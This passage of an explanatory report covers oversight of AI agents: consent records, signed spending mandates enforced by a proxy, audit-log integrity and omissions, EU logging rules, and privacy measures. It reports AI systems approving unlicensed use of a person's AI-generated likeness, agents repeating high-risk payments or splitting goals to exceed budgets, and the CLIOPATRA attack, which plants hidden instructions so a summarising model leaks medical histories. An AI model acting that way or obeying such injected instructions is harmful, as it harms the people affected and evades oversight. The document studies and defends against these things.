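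Kadaboina also tested the rules formally by describing the consent process in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and using the program TLC to explore every state the process could reach within set limits. All nine properties tested held. For example, no action took place without a consent record, no disputed clause produced a permit, and outdated consent always led eventually to a new record.

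The search covered at most three changes of policy, two changes to the agent and four adherence events per consent, so it could have missed a fault that appears only after a longer history. It also tested the specification, not the Python program, which has its own 35 unit tests and doesn't yet verify signatures. Neither the search nor the unit tests can show that an agent understood a clause or reported its configuration truthfully. Kadaboina acknowledges that the design assumes good faith. A false record wouldn't stop a violation, but Kadaboina argues that it would make the violation easier to prove.

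### Mandato: signed limits outside the agent

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a system that doesn't rely on the agent to check itself. A person signs a mandate listing what the agent may do, and a proxy between the agent and its tools enforces it. Maria's mandate might look like this:

| Part of the mandate | Maria's choice |
|---|---|
| Agent | This version of the health-advice app's agent |
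| Automatic | Repeat orders up to €30 |
| With her confirmation | Repeat orders from €30 to €100 |
| Total limit | €120 while the mandate is valid |
| Purpose | Her own repeat prescriptions |
| Valid until | 31 March |
| Passing authority to other agents | Not allowed |

The proxy uses fixed rules, not a language model, to permit the action, escalate it to a person or deny it. It denies anything the mandate doesn't mention. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. If Maria did let the agent pass on its authority, the agent could narrow the limits but not loosen them, for example by making an order that needs her confirmation automatic.

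To withdraw consent, Maria signs a revocation, which goes to the proxy. If the proxy's list of revocations is too old, the proxy refuses every action until it gets a newer list. Maria can also approve an action after the proxy has denied or escalated it. Her approval becomes a new log entry, and the original entry stays unchanged.

Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements. He plans to test whether the added delay stays within 5% of a tool's median running time for 95% of automatic actions. Even a finished version would enforce only the limits Maria wrote, so an attacker who took over the agent could spend her full €120 on repeat orders she doesn't need. Racioppi modelled the mandate on a contract in Italian civil law, but acknowledges that its legal status isn't settled.

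A mandate and a permit could work together. The mandate would show that Maria authorised the order, and the permit would show that the authority allowed the model to process the request.

### Licences for a person's likeness

Maria can sign a mandate because she uses the app, but someone whose face appears in another person's request has no chance to sign one, so the system has to rely on a record of what the person shown allowed. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) tested whether five AI systems (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi) respected such records.

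Across 1,014 runs, a fictional company asked to use Ren's own face in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. Most prompts stated that any use needed valid permission from the person shown, and all of them included a licence record. Some also included a provenance record, which describes where an image came from and whether AI generated it. The table gives the main results with the rule stated:

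| Licence record | Provenance record | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Granted for this purpose | None | 60 of 60 |
| Granted for another purpose only | None | 0 of 60 |
| Granted, then withdrawn | None | 0 of 60 |
| None found | None | 0 of 29 |
| None found | Included | 5 of 30 |
| None found | Included, naming the company as the file's copyright holder | 8 of 30 |
| Refused | Included | 0 of 30 |

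All 13 wrong approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren. The systems gave these approvals on the grounds that an AI-generated image shows no real person and needs no permission, although Ren was recognisable. A camera photograph with the same kinds of record produced no wrong approvals. Ren recommends stating explicitly that the rule covers any depiction of an identifiable person, including AI-generated images.

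The systems were less reliable when the prompt didn't state the rule. In 75 runs without a valid licence, they wrote the requested advertising material 12 times, and ChatGPT accounted for 9 of these. It added a warning each time, but the company would still have had its material. No system complied after a refusal or withdrawal in these runs. In a separate set of 30 runs that combined a refusal with a provenance record, one system wrote the material once.

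The pilot used one person's face and one AI-generated portrait, and ran each combination three times, so it shows that the error happens but not how often. The licences were only text in the prompt, which a dishonest company could invent. An authority could avoid both the error and invented licences by keeping its own register of licences and having the gateway look up their scope and status. Someone or something would still have to identify the person in the image.

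### One approval, several executions

Even a genuine approval can lead to more than the person agreed to. Suppose Maria approves one order and the pharmacy accepts it, but the pharmacy's reply never reaches the agent. The agent tries again. Because the first token has been used, the token system issues another, and Maria gets two orders even though each token worked only once.

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents create this situation. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and made the outcome uncertain in four ways. Across 10,152 runs, three for each combination, the agents proposed the same action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the confirmation got lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. These rates apply only when something has already gone wrong,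 not to all actions. But an issuer that tracked only which tokens had been used granted a new one for every repeated proposal.

The remedy is for the issuer to count how often it has used each approval. Its record identifies the action, the moment Maria confirmed it and the number of executions she allowed. If the agent asks again, the issuer finds the existing record instead of creating another. Each allowed execution moves through three stages:

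1. Issued: the agent may carry out the action.
2. Prepared: the issuer reserves the execution before anyone contacts the pharmacy. Only one request can make this change, even if several arrive together.
3. Committed: the pharmacy has confirmed the order.

If the system crashes after stage 2, it retries with the same order identifier. A pharmacy that recognises the identifier returns the earlier result and doesn't send the medicine again. For an approval that allows *b* executions, the design aims to guarantee that

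orders placed ≤ executions prepared ≤ executions issued ≤ *b*

The first inequality holds only if the pharmacy recognises repeated identifiers. A service that recognised them produced no duplicates in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the system, but a service that didn't recognise them did produce duplicates. The count added about a millisecond per action. An ordinary central database with no special token format worked equally well, so an authority that already issues permits could add the count to its existing records.

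The issuer also has to recognise when two requests are for the same action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that after a timeout, an agent may change the details of a request, split it or switch tools. Xu and colleagues converted requests to a standard form before comparing them, which cut the share of equivalent requests that went undetected from 13.9% to 0.9%.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keep the issuer's count of approval uses outside the agent's conversation, because returning the agent to an earlier state could otherwise erase the evidence that it had used an approval. In their tests, a log of tool calls alone missed approvals reused after such a reset.

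Counting use under each approval can't stop an agent from collecting many approvals. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) shows that an agent that splits a goal into *n* tasks, each with its own budget *B*, can use up to *nB* in total. If Maria approves €30 for each of five tasks, the agent can spend €150 without exceeding any single limit, unless the issuer also sets a limit across tasks.

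## How can an auditor tell that the log is complete and unaltered?

A spending limit across tasks and any later investigation both depend on the issuer having an accurate record of past approvals. When the pharmacist complains about the health-advice app, its maker would benefit if somebody edited the entries for the worst answers, or if those answers had never been logged.

Cryptography works well for detecting edits to the log, as long as someone outside the log-keeper's control holds a small piece of data. It can't detect a request that was never logged, so finding omissions requires a second record kept by someone else.

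### What an entry has to contain

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance work that lists the fields an AI agent's log entry needs: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data accessed and their sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check and a tamper-evident timestamp. The paper also notes that the system should write the entry when the event happens, not reconstruct it at the end of the job.

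A complete log also records the model's configuration. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which model version the customer was using, which instructions and settings were active, and who approved them. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and emails.

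No single party can fill in every field for the health-advice app:

| Field | Application | Model host | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The account | A pseudonym, if the app sends one | A pseudonym, if the app sends one |
| Prompt | The text it sent | The text the model read | A hash, or the text if it passes through the gateway |
| Answer | The text it displayed | The text the model wrote | A hash, or the text if it passes through the gateway |
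| Model version | The version it requested | The version it ran | The version it approved |
| Approval | A copy of the permit | A copy of the permit | The rule applied, the result and any human reviewer |
| Changes to the product | Its own revision history | Standing instructions in each request | The registration and its updates |

Several rows contain two or three records of the same fact, which should match. If the app displayed a dose but the host's copy of the answer has none, the auditor knows to investigate that discrepancy.

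An entry such as "order approved" can also leave unclear how far an action got. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, separates four kinds of record, none of which implies the next. If Maria's agent reorders a medicine, a Decision record covers the gateway's approval, and a Control record covers the instruction being sent or received. An Execution record gives the agent's own account of placing the order, and an Effect record gives what somebody observed afterwards, such as a confirmed order at the pharmacy. The format also includes separate hashes of the action the gateway authorised and the action the agent carried out, so an auditor can check that they match.

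### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the hash of the entry before it. Real logs use SHA-256 or a similar function, which is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. Each entry is a number made of the time followed by 1 for an allowed request or 0 for a refused one. Its hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the entry, is divided by 997. The first entry uses 1 as the previous hash.

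| Entry | As a number | Original hash | Hash after someone changes entry 2 to "allowed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:00, allowed | 14001 | 74 | 74 |
| 2. 14:01, refused | 14010 | 352 | 353 |
| 3. 14:02, allowed | 14021 | 8 | 39 |
| 4. 14:03, allowed | 14031 | 321 | 285 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 and nothing else. The auditor recomputes its hash, gets 353 and finds 352 in the log. If the employee corrects that hash as well, entry 3 no longer fits. The employee has to rewrite every later hash, and the chain then ends in 285. An auditor who wrote down 321 beforehand will see that somebody has altered the log. (The toy hash is easy to cheat, because adding 997 to an entry leaves its hash unchanged. Nobody knows how to do anything similar with SHA-256.)

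An auditor who had not written down 321 would find nothing wrong with the rewritten chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work on genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes.

Cutting off the end is even easier, because the first three entries still form a valid chain, ending in 8. Someone else therefore has to hold both the latest hash and the number of entries. Computing the hashes with a secret key, as in a MAC, helps against an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key.

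The outside copy protects only the entries made before it. If the authority in the running example publishes its latest hash once an hour, it could still rewrite up to about 42,000 recent entries without contradicting any published hash.

The holder of the copy must also be independent. Abak requires a witness to have a different identity and key from the log-keeper. It also requires the auditor to have accepted the witness as independent, because one company can easily own two keys. Even then, a dishonest witness could confirm one version of the log to the auditor and another to the application. Auditors can catch this by comparing the hashes they received.

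Deleting old messages doesn't have to break the chain. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted text of requests after a set period but keeps their rows. Each row's hash covers a fingerprint of the content and the decision, not the encrypted text, so the chain still passes the check.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

An auditor needs every entry after entry 1 to check entry 1 against the latest hash in a chain. If three companies shared a log, the maker of the health-advice app would have to show the auditor the other companies' entries to prove that its own was in the log.

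A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With the toy method, each entry's hash is now the remainder after dividing it by 997, which gives 43, 52, 63 and 73. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 31, add the right one and again keep the remainder:

- Entries 1 and 2: 31 × 43 + 52 = 1,385, which leaves 388.
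- Entries 3 and 4: 31 × 63 + 73 = 2,026, which leaves 32.
- Root: 31 × 388 + 32 = 12,060, which leaves 96.

Suppose the authority has published the root, 96, and the app's maker wants to prove that entry 3 is in the log. The authority supplies 73, the hash of entry 4, and 388, the hash of the first half. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get 63, combines it with 73 to get 32, and combines 388 with 32 to get 96. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor has seen no entry except the third. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

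The tree also helps an auditor find which entry was changed. If someone changes entry 2 to "allowed", its hash becomes 53, the first half's hash becomes 389 and the root becomes 127. An auditor with a copy of the original tree sees that the second half's hash is still 32 and searches only the first half. In a log of a million entries, the auditor can find the altered entry in about 20 such steps.

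Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses this kind of tree. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) adapts the idea to licences that allow AI companies to use publishers' articles. Certificate Transparency also has consistency proofs, which show that a newer root covers every entry that an older root covered, so the log-keeper can add entries but can't remove any unnoticed.

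### Requests that nobody recorded

Suppose the health-advice app keeps its own log and never records the refused request at 14:01. The other three entries still form a valid chain and a valid tree, and every hash is correct. Any copy of the latest hash that an outsider holds also matches the log, because the outsider received it after the omission.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives this argument as a short proof. An action left out of the log changes neither the signed entries nor the outside checkpoints, so both pass whether or not the action took place. The paper also cites an experiment with a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the experimenters had introduced, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

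With such a log, an auditor can show that an application did something it was not allowed to do by comparing a single authentic entry with a complete list of permissions. Showing that the application committed no violations is much harder, because even a large number of authentic entries can't establish that it did nothing else.

Gaps in numbering can reveal missing log entries, but an application that numbers its own entries could omit a request before assigning it a number. If the authority numbers its permits instead, and an application reports 5,001 and 5,003, the application's operator has to explain what happened to 5,002. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of AI agents, uses recorders that number their entries at five points, where agents call models, use tools, send messages, write to memory and delegate work. A request that bypasses the recorders gets no number, a limit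 that *HANSARD* acknowledges. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In some settings, a later checkpoint can deter omission. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes that companies refuse to release code written by AI agents unless it comes with a signed record of the sessions that produced it. A developer who records nothing then can't release the code, but one who records three sessions out of four probably can, because the signature doesn't show that the list of sessions is complete. The health-advice app has no such checkpoint, since the user has already read the answer by the time an auditor checks the log.

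### Comparing three records

An authority can look for omissions by comparing its own list of permits, the host's list of requests served, and the application's list of requests reported. The nonce in each permit identifies that request in all three lists.

Suppose that in one day the authority issues 100,000 permits to the health-advice app, the host lists 99,700 requests and the app reports 99,600. The 300 unused permits may be harmless, since connections drop and people close the app. But 100 requests, about one in 1,000, reached the model and are missing from the app's report. The authority has to compare the nonces one by one, because an app that left out 100 requests and invented another 100 would still report the right total.

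| Permit issued | Request served | Request reported | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal use |
| Yes | Yes | No | The application left the request out |
| Yes | No | No | The connection failed, or the user gave up |
| Yes | No | Yes | The host's list is incomplete, or another model wrote the answer |
| No | Yes | Yes | The gateway was failing open, or the application bypassed it |
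| No | Yes | No | Somebody used a stolen key, or the application bypassed the gateway and hid it |

These explanations for a mismatch are only tentative and need to be checked. A request sent just before midnight can appear under Monday in one list and Tuesday in another, so the authority should wait before treating it as missing. Abak's software for comparing records distinguishes between a definite failure, a missing record, a check it could not carry out and an unclear result. If an authority suspended applications for every mismatch, it would suspend some of them because of bad connections.

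The comparison is weaker evidence when one company keeps two of the lists. If OpenAI is both authority and host, an outsider gets the lists of permits and served requests from the same source. The financial-services company with its own gateway has a better check because it can compare its log with each vendor's invoice, and a vendor that charges per request has a good reason to count every request.

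If a request is missing from all three lists, comparing them won't reveal it. The app's operator and the host could agree to hide the request, or the operator could send it to an open-weight model on its own computer. To find a request that the host has hidden, an auditor would need evidence of what the host's machines were doing, because the host's records would match the other lists.

### How many requests to check

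Software can compare millions of nonces in seconds, so an authority that has all three lists should normally compare them in full. Sampling is useful when each check takes time or effort, for example because the app's maker keeps the log on its own servers and looks up individual entries on request.

If an application omits a share *a* of its requests at random, an auditor who checks *n* requests from the host's list misses every omission with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ, the same formula that applied to OML's secret questions. If the application omits one request in 1,000 and the auditor checks 3,000, that probability is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor finds at least one omission about 95% of the time.

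| Share omitted | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, the number of checks an auditor needs for a 95% chance of detecting an omission is three divided by the share of entries omitted. The size of the log hardly affects this number unless the sample is a large part of the log.

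The auditor has to draw the sample from the host's list, because a sample from the application's own report would never reveal a request that the application left out. The host's list must also be complete, since the auditor can't draw a request that is missing from it. Checking some permits against the host's list as well would reveal requests that the authority approved but the host left out, though it would also turn up many permits that nobody used.

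Random sampling detects careless omissions from the log more reliably than deliberate ones. A dishonest maker would leave out only the worst answers, perhaps 10 in 100,000, and 3,000 random checks would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a missing one. The auditor can improve those odds by checking every request that a classifier flagged and sampling randomly from the rest.

Baskaran and colleagues test whether records are true by sampling them. By default, a central broker downloads 5% of the licensed articles again and compares the hash of each with the hashes that the publisher and the AI company reported. This gives a 5% chance of catching a publisher that misreports once and a 95% chance of catching one that misreports 59 times. The method fails for pages that change often, and it would mostly fail for language models too, because the same prompt often gets a different answer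 the second time.

### Patterns across applications

A log that covers many applications can show patterns that no single operator would notice. For example, one person might ask the tutoring app about a chemical reaction, ask the health-advice app about symptoms of exposure to its product, and have the coding tool write a program that searches for suppliers. Each request looks ordinary to the company that receives it, but an analyst who saw all three would probably want to know more.

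An analyst would need some way to connect requests sent through different applications, and the safety identifiers that applications send usually differ from one application to the next. Matching hashes would reveal the same attack prompt sent through fifty applications, but only if the gateway hashes the user's message separately from each application's standing instructions. Rewording the message changes its hash, so this method finds only exact copies. A log of the full text would allow a search by meaning, but it would be much worse for privacy.

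Misuse reports from the large providers give some support for looking beyond single exchanges. In June 2025 OpenAI described a malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation, made one small improvement to the code and abandoned the account. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had split cyberattacks on roughly thirty organisations into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own. In both cases, any one conversation or task revealed much less about the misuse than the full set did.

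These reports are weaker evidence for a log that spans applications. They mainly concern use of the providers' own products, where the provider holds the account details and the full text. A gateway that stores pseudonyms and hashes holds much less information. Providers also choose which cases to publish and can't count the ones they missed, so the reports don't show how often this kind of detection succeeds. One provider's log also wouldn't help against somebody who uses a different provider for each step.

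Linking requests also causes false alarms. When thirty pupils paste the same homework question into the tutoring app on the same evening, their accounts look rather like thirty accounts controlled by one person.

### Three recent designs

Recent proposals for AI audit logs differ a good deal in how far they have got:

| Design | What it records | Protection against changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
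| LLM audit trails | A model's training, approvals, deployment and use | Hash chain, with optional signatures and outside copies | Working proof of concept, with no field trial |
| AIREP | Decisions, instructions, actions and effects | Hash chain, signatures and an optional outside witness | Beta software, tested for correctness but not in production |
| Aegon | Licences for AI companies to use published content | Merkle tree with signed roots | Specified only |

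Ojewale and colleagues released a small open-source Python library that can attach to a web service and record the time taken and the hashes of each request and response. Staff can also use its commands to record approvals, exceptions to the rules and formal statements, which puts human decisions in the same chain as technical events. These records would have helped the hypothetical bank establish who approved which version, but its investigators would still have had to interview staff to learn why the advice was wrong.

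The library's verification program recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues write that this kind of check confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. With their library's plain chain, however, the check can detect truncation only if the auditor has the latest hash from another source. They suggest storing such hashes with an outside service, but their proof of concept doesn't do this. They describe the overhead as modest but give no measurements.

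Abak has tested AIREP more thoroughly, mainly to see whether different programs process the same record the same way. Before the beta release in September 2026, all 54 commands in the validation run succeeded on the project's own computer. An outside developer then wrote a separate program to verify records, and its output matched the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. The project traced the one mismatch to an error in the expected result.

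Another outsider wrote a program that produces records, but for an earlier version of AIREP, so nobody has yet shown independent producers and verifiers working together on the same version. Abak gives no figures for speed or storage and reports no independent security audit. A company could also sign a false record, and AIREP would accept it as authentic.

Aegon's ledger borrows from Certificate Transparency but is not public. One broker keeps it in an ordinary database, issues the licences and publishes the signed roots. Baskaran and colleagues call the broker a trusted third party and acknowledge that an attacker who took it over would put the licences, ledger and billing at risk.

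They also acknowledge that an AI company could bypass the log by fetching an article with a proper licence, which would produce a clean set of records, while copying the text into a separate training system. Their evaluation consists of planned experiments and performance targets, such as checking a licence in under 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

AIREP's records are the closest fit for the health-advice app because they keep the authority's approval separate from what the host and the app did afterwards. None of the three designs would detect a request that all the parties left out of the log.

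### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the text, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. The Act sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

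Under Article 19, a system's provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

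None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by a year for products covered by Annex I. The dates are now:

| System | Logging and log-keeping duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
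| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for as long as its maker makes no significant design changes. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had come out by then.

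In the running example, the coding tool is probably outside these rules. The tutoring app could fall under them if schools use it to assess pupils, and the health-advice app could if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

Even then, the duties would mostly cover the application's own log. Article 12 doesn't require the host of a general-purpose model to list the requests it serves, so an authority that wants to compare records must get that list by contract or under another law. It also doesn't mention hash chains, outside copies or any other protection against editing.

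The amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain the data and documents it needs, and fine them for giving incomplete or misleading answers. But a retention order can't recover what a company has already deleted. If the pharmacist complains in September about an answer from January, a company that keeps its logs for only six months will no longer have the record.

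## How much must the authority see of what people write?

If the health-advice app had kept its logs longer, an auditor could have read the January answer that the pharmacist complained about. But it would also have kept every other user's symptoms, including the diagnoses that Maria typed in for her father. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't.

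An authority can intrude less on people's privacy by receiving less of what they write, having software rather than people read it, or deleting it sooner. Each of these measures also makes some misuse harder to find.

### What the authority can find at each level

The table lists five designs from most to least revealing and compares what the authority would learn from each if the health-advice app began recommending doses.

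| What the authority receives | What it could learn about the doses | Other misuse it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Every answer that contains a dose | Single dangerous requests, plans spread over many requests, misuse nobody expected | Anything people do outside the model |
| Flagged text only | The answers that a classifier recognised as doses | Known kinds of dangerous request | A series of requests that each look harmless |
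| A category label for each request | Which pseudonymous users got "dosing advice" | Applications that drift from their purpose, users who keep returning to a risky subject | Whether a particular request was harmful |
| Counts | That dosing advice rose from 0% to 3% of answers | Sudden changes, large-scale spam | Rare misuse, and who is responsible |
| Cryptographic evidence alone | Nothing, until somebody hands over the text | Edited or missing records, requests without a permit | Any misuse in an approved request |

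The main advantage of full text over flagged text, which contains only what the classifier recognised at the time, is that the authority can search it later for what the classifier missed. If the authority learns of a new trick in June, for example, it can search the full text from May for it.

Some software still has to read the text to produce a label or a count. If the app labels its own traffic, a dishonest developer can label messages about doses as general information. If the model host does the labelling, the authority has to rely on the host's classifier and can't check the labels against the text.

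Counts are useful for judging how common a problem is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke the company's election rules, which would be about five in a sample of that size. That is good evidence that such requests were rare on Claude, but the percentage alone wouldn't help anyone find or stop the users who made them.

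### Guessing the text behind a hash

Even a log that stores only hashes can reveal what people wrote if their questions follow a pattern, as many questions to a health app do. Suppose someone with a copy of the log suspects that a user asked "Can I take X with Y?" With 2,000 common medicines, there are about 4 million such questions. A laptop can hash them all in seconds, and a match shows which medicines the user asked about.

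If the hash also covers the app's standing instructions, the attacker needs those too. But the instructions may be the same for every user, and the app's maker knows them. Long conversations are much safer, because hardly anyone could guess several paragraphs word for word.

The app can prevent guessing by joining a random secret value *r* to the text before hashing:

log entry = H(r ‖ text)

The app stores the random value *r* with the conversation and gives both to an auditor on request. If *r* is 32 bytes long, anyone without it would have to search 2²⁵⁶ possible values to test each guess at the conversation's text. The app still can't substitute a different conversation later, because it would have to find another text and random value with the same hash. It could claim to have lost *r*, so the authority should treat a missing value like a missing conversation.

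Random values also make deletion easier. If Maria withdraws her consent, the app can destroy her conversation and its *r*. The entry stays in the hash chain, but nobody can test guesses against it any more.

If the gateway computes a MAC of every message with the same secret key, identical messages get identical tags, so the authority can still find one attack prompt sent through fifty applications. Fresh random values would make all fifty entries different. But anyone who holds the key can test guesses against the whole log, so the authority should keep it away from the people who can read the log.

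### How a trusted execution environment works

Sometimes software has to read the text although the people running it shouldn't. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program so that even the computer's administrator can't normally look at its memory. Before sending anything, a user's device checks what is running there, a process called remote attestation:

1. The device sends the TEE a fresh random number.
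2. The hardware hashes the program that it has loaded. It signs this hash, known as a measurement, together with the random number and a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
3. The device checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of programs it accepts.
4. The device uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection that only that program can read.

TEEs are fast enough for large models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, reports an overhead below 7% for most language-model requests on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Apple already uses hardware attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests on Apple's servers.

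Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. A program that forwarded every prompt to the authority would pass the check if its measurement were on the list. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that measurement.

Researchers have also extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels, such as small differences in timing, and the size and timing of messages remain visible from outside. Customers can't add this protection on their own. Zhou and colleagues found that every cryptographic or hardware defence they surveyed needs the provider's cooperation.

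### A gateway that its operator can't read

The operator of an ordinary gateway can read or change each request, or charge for an expensive model while using a cheap one. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, cite a measurement of 428 model routers that found malicious code inserted into the instructions models return for operating tools. Their design splits the gateway between the operator's ordinary servers, which handle accounts, quotas and storage, and a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which handles the text.

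The program inside the TEE decrypts the client's request, chooses a model provider that both the client and the operator allow, and sends the request there over a second encrypted connection. The provider has to read the request to answer it.

| Party | Can it read the prompt and answer? | What else it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway operator | No | Times, message lengths, the provider used, token counts, the charge, hashes of the request and answer |
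| Program inside the TEE | Yes | The credentials for the provider's account |
| Model provider | Yes | The account that the gateway uses |

To test the separation, Wang and Tian put recognisable markers in a prompt, an answer and a provider credential, then searched everything the operator's servers had received. They found all three markers with an ordinary gateway and none with the protected one. They acknowledge that the hashes have the weakness described above. An operator who has narrowed a request to two candidates can hash both and see which matches.

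When an answer is complete, the program signs a closing record, which the client checks against its own copy of the request and answer. A valid record shows:

- which provider and model name the program called, and any failed attempts before that
- that the client received the complete answer the program sent
- how many tokens the provider reported, and the charge at the agreed prices

A client might allow provider B only if provider A fails first. In one test, the researchers deleted the failed attempt at A from the record, and the client's software rejected the result because nothing left in the record justified using B.

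The closing record can't show that the provider ran the model it named or counted the tokens correctly. The operator can also drop messages or withhold records, and Wang and Tian state that the protocol does not guarantee a complete log. An authority using this gateway would still have to compare its records with someone else's to find missing requests.

The extra work takes little time. With one request at a time, the protected gateway added 0.44 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile delay. Its peak throughput was 10,650 requests a second, compared with 13,500 for an ordinary gateway. These figures come from a single Apple computer with a simulated provider and no TEE. In a separate trial on Amazon's TEE service, Nitro Enclaves, each session began with about 5 milliseconds to check the attestation and 4 to set up encryption. Live requests typically took over 3 seconds each, so the added delay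 is unlikely to be an obstacle. The trial completed only 30 of them, far too few to show how reliable the system would be in daily use.

The design doesn't screen content. An authority could add a classifier to the program in the TEE and release only its output. The authority would then see only category labels, and wouldn't have to trust the application to assign them. Each change to the classifier's code would produce a new measurement, which clients could refuse. The authority could avoid this by loading its rules as separate data, as the gateway does with prices and routes, but clients would then need another way to find out what the rules are.

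### What encrypted traffic gives away

Many assistants send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Weiss and colleagues on services that sent one token, or word fragment, per encrypted packet. The length of each packet revealed the length of the token. A language model trained on these lengths reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%, without breaking the encryption.

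Anyone who can observe the connection, including a network operator or a state, could try this. A provider can make it much harder by padding packets to a standard size or sending several tokens together. Padding adds some extra data, and grouping tokens makes the text appear less smoothly.

Response times can also leak text. Providers often save the processed beginning of a prompt so that the next request with the same beginning runs faster. If customers share this cache, one of them can send a guess at how another's prompt begins and check whether the answer arrives sooner. Zhou and colleagues report that a late 2024 audit of 17 API providers detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users.

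### Summaries that hide individual conversations

An authority can also have software read everything and report only what large groups of conversations have in common. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that does this for Anthropic:

1. A language model describes each conversation's topic and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
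3. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another check removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the million daily requests in the running example would cost about $490 a day.

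Clio can find misuse that is invisible in single conversations. Anthropic used it to uncover and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. But to ban anyone, staff must be able to trace a group of conversations back to its accounts, so a system used for enforcement can't hide individuals as thoroughly as one used only for research.

Summaries can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that summaries sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems, partly because the prompts used to produce them encourage clear descriptions of harm. An authority that saw only summaries might mistake a group of toxicology students for poisoners and be unable to correct the error by checking the original text.

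Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose the attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention the same details and contain hidden instructions for Clio's language models. The target's conversation brings the group to 50, and the instructions make the summary reveal what the target wrote.

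On a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations, the attack extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always correct. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. With 100,000 conversations, the attack was still precise, but fewer conversations were vulnerable.

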